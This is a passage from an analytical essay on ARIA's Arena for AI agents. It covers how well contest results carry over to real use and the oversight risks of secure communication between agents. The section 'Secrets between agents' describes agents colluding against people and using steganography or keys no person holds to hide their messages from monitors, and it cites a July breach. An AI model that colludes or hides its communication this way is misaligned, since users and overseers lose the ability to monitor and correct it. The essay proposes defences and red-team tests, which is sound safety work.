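Even an honest winner may do badly outside the Arena. Contestants prepare for the contest, whereas ordinary users give vague instructions and approve things without reading them. A fraudster may be able to steal far more than ARIA offers in prizes and has no reason to reveal how.

ARIA intends to send engineers to help organisations install the tools. It told applicants that tools should do well both in the Arena and in the real world, but also that a tool's use and performance in the Arena would count as proof that it is feasible. The thesis lists how to move safely from challenges to real use as an open question.

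ARIA could answer part of this question with a follow-up study that installs several agents with different Arena scores in small trials, with the consent of everyone involved, and compares how often they break their policies. If the agents ranked in roughly the same order as in the Arena, buyers could rely on Arena results when choosing an agent, though they would still need their own estimate of how often it will fail.

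### Secrets between agents

Better security between agents can make them harder to supervise. ARIA warns that agents that know cryptography might collude against people. It wants to study several such abilities, including steganography, the hiding of one message inside another, which would let agents conceal what they are really communicating from anyone monitoring them.

Investigators could reconstruct the July breach because the agents left readable messages. If the agents had encrypted those messages with keys that no person held, OpenAI would have found only unreadable data.

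ARIA acknowledges the danger in its thesis but doesn't resolve it. It argues that agents are coming anyway and need proper infrastructure. This is a good reason to study secure communication between agents, but not to keep their messages secret from their own users. The borrower in the loan example needs privacy from the lender, and she can have it while her own agent stores a full record for her. The Arena could require such a record for entry. It could also run challenges in which red teams try to draw other agents into a secret agreement against their users, with a prize for the agent that refuses and reports the attempt.
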